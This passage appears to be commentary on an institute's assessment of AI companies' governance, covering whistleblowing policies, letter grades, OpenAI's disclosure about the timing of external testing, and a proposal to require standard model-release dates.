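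The guidance also treats a low number of public leaks as a good sign, on the view that a healthy company deals with problems internally. But few leaks could equally mean that staff are frightened or that nobody noticed anything. The reviewers seem to have been aware of this. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where the institute found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation, some reviewers saw little to evaluate and others noted the clean record. All three companies still got an F for governance and accountability, as did xAI, while OpenAI got a C despite having by far the most critical insiders. That ordering is probably right, because marking companies down for each insider account would reward those whose staff say nothing.

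The institute was stricter about companies' silence on whistleblowing policies, giving no points where it had no information. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their internal reporting systems work, for keeping secure records of reports and for stating how long they keep them. Some may do all this privately, but the scores mean that even Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that publish a full policy, give outsiders no figures on how many concerns their staff raise.

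The institute also surveyed the companies, and one answer resembles facts that usually only insiders reveal. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The practice may have broken no rule, but the disclosure gives outsiders the order of testing and internal use, which system cards often omit. No other company explained how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI drew specific criticism for answering a question its competitors had avoided.

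Assessors could reduce that penalty for candour by asking every company for the same few dates for each major model: when internal use began, when outside testing finished, when the review body approved it and when a member of the public first used it. They could mark a refusal to answer at least as harshly as a bad answer. A company could still lie, but a former employee can disprove a false date much more easily than a general assurance that the process worked.
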